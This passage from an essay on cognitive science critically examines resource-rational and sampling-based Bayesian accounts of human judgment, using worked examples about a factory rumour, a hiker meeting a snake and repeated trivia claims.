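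Lieder and Griffiths also say that optimality is a tool for generating hypotheses, and that even its successes can't prove people are resource-rational. This is a fair reply to anyone who accuses them of excusing every human error, but it weakens their claim to explain why biases exist. If people have some process through an accident of evolution, a researcher could still discover it by assuming it was optimal, but its optimality wouldn't be the reason people have it.

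The illusory truth effect is a difficult case for the optimality claim. Most experiments use trivia, and Lieder and Griffiths expect mental abilities that have little to do with important decisions to save effort even when this reduces accuracy. That would allow for a large error about trivia, but it would equally allow for an error in the opposite direction. The prediction that repetition raises belief comes from assumptions about salience and weights, not from optimality.

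### When sampling is no easier than calculating

The usual argument for sampling is that exact Bayesian inference is too hard. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), point out that approximate inference can be too hard as well. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, meaning the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of hypotheses grows. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard.

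When people average over samples, unlike when they look for the best explanation, the error doesn't depend on the number of possibilities. But the formula for that error assumes that people can draw from the right distribution. According to Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, drawing perfect samples is in general as hard as calculating the distribution. Suppose a story about the factory involves twenty yes-or-no unknowns, every combination is equally likely beforehand, and the evidence fits only one of the 1,048,576 combinations. A person who imagined combinations at random would need about 727,000 draws for an even chance of finding the right one, and each further unknown would double that number. Making small changes to one combination wouldn't help, because all the wrong ones fit equally badly and the person couldn't tell which changes brought them closer to the right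 one.

Most everyday problems have more structure. If each unknown depended directly only on the one before it, a person could work along the chain, using fewer than 80 probabilities instead of a million. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for such restrictions, and they don't deny that minds approximate. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues argue that researchers could give a rational explanation that respects such limits while claiming only that people behave as if they calculated the rational answer.

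This objection is weak against the simple models of repetition, in which a person only has to judge what share of some memories supports a claim. It is stronger against the idea that sampling makes Bayesian inference manageable in general. The proposed remedy also creates a problem for sampling theories, because in the chain example the restriction makes the exact calculation manageable too. The difficulty of exact inference then no longer explains why people would sample, so a theorist would have to show that a few draws take less effort than the exact method.

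The meaning of "approximate" is also unclear when samples are tiny. Someone who recalls a single memory and answers 0 or 1 is never close to a true value of 0.2, although the average answer of many such people would be if their memories were sampled fairly. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three readings of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each.

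### Looking for Bayes' rule itself

In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), Xue and Rahnev have since suggested testing whether the mind's procedures explicitly use Bayes' rule, a question that experiments could answer more directly. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind solves, the procedure it follows and the nerve cells that carry out the procedure. Researchers who call cognition Bayesian often mean only that Bayes' rule describes the problem and its solution, but a Bayesian model that fits the data well can make it seem that people follow the rule step by step.

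Under this proposal, a model is explicitly Bayesian if one of its steps applies Bayes' rule, even if it starts from a bad prior. Suppose lopsided memories lead a listener to set the prior probability of the factory closing at 0.5 instead of 0.2. Applying the rule to the neighbour's rumour then gives 0.75 instead of 0.43, so the listener is badly wrong but still explicitly Bayesian. Someone with many exemplars in memory could come close to 0.43 by weighting each one by its similarity to the present case. No step in that procedure multiplies a prior by a likelihood, so the model would not be explicitly Bayesian, although its designers built it to approximate Bayesian inference. Xue and Rahnev say that this would be true of certain sampling models.

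They call their criterion unambiguous, but some sampling models are hard to classify. In the local sampling model of Dasgupta and colleagues, a person compares two hypotheses by multiplying the prior and likelihood of each, which is Bayes' rule in ratio form. But the person never calculates a posterior probability, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the model meets the criterion.

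The test would compare how well the two kinds of model fit people's behaviour in a particular task. Xue and Rahnev recommend simple tasks with many conditions, such as judging the tilt of a striped patch under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, 64 combinations in all. In studies of how confident people are in what they see, models based on the strength of the sensory evidence have done better than models that apply Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary, and two of the three studies they cite as support are their own.

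If the hypothesis kept failing, it would be wrong to say that people work through Bayes' rule in those tasks. Their answers could still resemble the rule's, and a theorist could still use the rule to describe the problem people are solving. We would also learn little about repeated claims. Xue and Rahnev consider memory for real-world events too complex for the test, since too many models are possible. And people could either weight memories by salience or merely count them without using Bayes' rule, so the result would not show which they do.

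### Good decisions from false beliefs

Even a truly resource-rational process may produce false beliefs. A hiker who meets a snake, for example, could go closer for a look. A safe look is worth 1 unit of utility, a bite is worth −10,000, and one approach in a thousand ends in a bite. The expected utility of approaching is about −9, so the hiker should stay away.

With utility-weighted sampling, 91 per cent of the outcomes that come to mind are bites. A hiker who recalls a single outcome will make the right decision 91 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a hiker who recalls outcomes in proportion to how often they happen. But a hiker who estimates what share of approaches end in a bite by counting what comes to mind will answer 91 per cent on average. Weighting the memories correctly helps little. With five draws, the average answer is still 62 per cent, because often all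 five memories are of bites. Even with fifty draws it is about 1 per cent, ten times the true figure.

The false estimate does no harm while the hiker uses it only to avoid snakes. But a friend in thick boots, for whom a bite would have a utility of only −100, might ask the hiker for advice. The friend's expected utility from approaching is about +0.9, so it is worthwhile, but if the hiker says that nine approaches in ten end in a bite, the friend will stay away. The true frequency would have served both, because each could have combined it with their own utilities.

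The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why anyone ought to be resource-rational, and suggests that defenders of the standard would need to connect it to something worth having, such as reliability, accuracy or well-being. Lieder and Griffiths reply that its authority comes from expected utility theory, since a resource-rational mind gets as much utility over a lifetime as its limits allow. On this standard, a true belief is valuable only as far as it raises utility, so the hiker can fully meet the standard and still be wrong about snakes.

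### What the hiker believes

The hiker may not believe that bites are common. Icard proposes that for many everyday judgments, a person's subjective probability for an event is the rate at which their internal model of the world would generate it. In one of Icard's examples, a small simulated network generates rooms containing some combination of a chair, lamp, window, stove and sink. A chair appears in 81 per cent of rooms when the network generates only rooms with a window and a lamp, and in 24 per cent when it generates only rooms with a stove and a sink. The network's ten connection strengths determine all 80 conditional probabilities of this kind, although none of them is stored explicitly.

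This account makes it puzzling to say that people recall extreme events too often. If the hiker's probability of a bite is the rate at which bites come to mind, then it is 0.91, and Icard asks what that is too high compared with. One possible answer is that the hiker has a lower probability stored elsewhere, which fear distorts during recall. Icard leans towards the view that the high rate is the hiker's state of uncertainty, because it guides what the hiker does. Many people are frightened by a snake before they consider how rare dangerous ones are.

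The friend in boots shows a difficulty with this view. If the friend's memory also follows utility-weighted sampling, a bite makes up about 9 per cent of the outcomes that come to mind. Treating 0.09 as the probability of a bite gives an expected utility of about −8, which implies that the friend should stay away. But in the model of Lieder and colleagues, the friend compares how many good and bad outcomes come to mind, finds mostly good ones, and correctly takes a look. A bite already comes to mind more often because it would be so bad, so multiplying that rate by the utility counts the badness twice. Icard requires a subjective probability to combine sensibly with utility in guiding action, and in this model the recall rate does not do so in the usual way.

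It may be more accurate to say that the friend is disposed to decide well and has no settled opinion about how common bites are until someone asks. People also have opinions that don't depend on what comes to mind. After reading a park notice that gave the figure as one in a thousand, the hiker could believe it and still think mostly of bites. Icard compares such cases to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls aliefs, automatic reactions that resemble beliefs but are not under rational control. Icard notes that people can override these reactions when the snake is behind glass in a museum.

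Some judgments probably involve no sampling. If asked to bet on a single roll of a die with five red faces and one green, nearly everyone would choose red. A person who imagined three rolls and chose the more common colour would choose green about 7 per cent of the time. Icard therefore expects sampling mainly in moderately difficult problems, where people have a rich intuitive model to draw on.

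### Whether the belief is justified

Suppose the hiker has read no notice, has recalled a few outcomes and believes that most approaches end in a bite. Philosophers who tie justification to reliability would call this belief unjustified, because the method behind it seldom gives a true answer to questions of this kind. Others ask whether the person used their evidence and abilities responsibly. On that view, the hiker may be justified, or at least blameless, if any better method would have taken more time or mental effort than they could spare.

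In *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational?*, Levy (2023) rejects the argument that people are rational because their minds approximate Bayesian reasoning. He allows that assuming rationality under limited resources may be a sound way to do research, but this doesn't necessarily show that people's beliefs are well founded.

Whether a false belief is resource-rational depends largely on whether the person who holds it can predict the error. Suppose a hiker who sees a snake overestimates how common bites are because frightening events come to mind too easily. If only a psychologist knows about this tendency, the hiker has no reason to distrust the estimate. A hiker who also knows about it has evidence against the estimate and could decline to give a figure, since staying away from the snake doesn't require one. Saying "I don't know how common bites are, but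 I'm not going near it" takes no more effort than the false belief and leads to the same decision, so the false belief wasn't the best the hiker could do with limited resources.

A reader who remembers seeing a doubtful claim several times is in a similar position. Unless those appearances were evidence for the claim, the reader can keep their original opinion, and a mistaken belief about trivia usually wouldn't help them avoid any danger.
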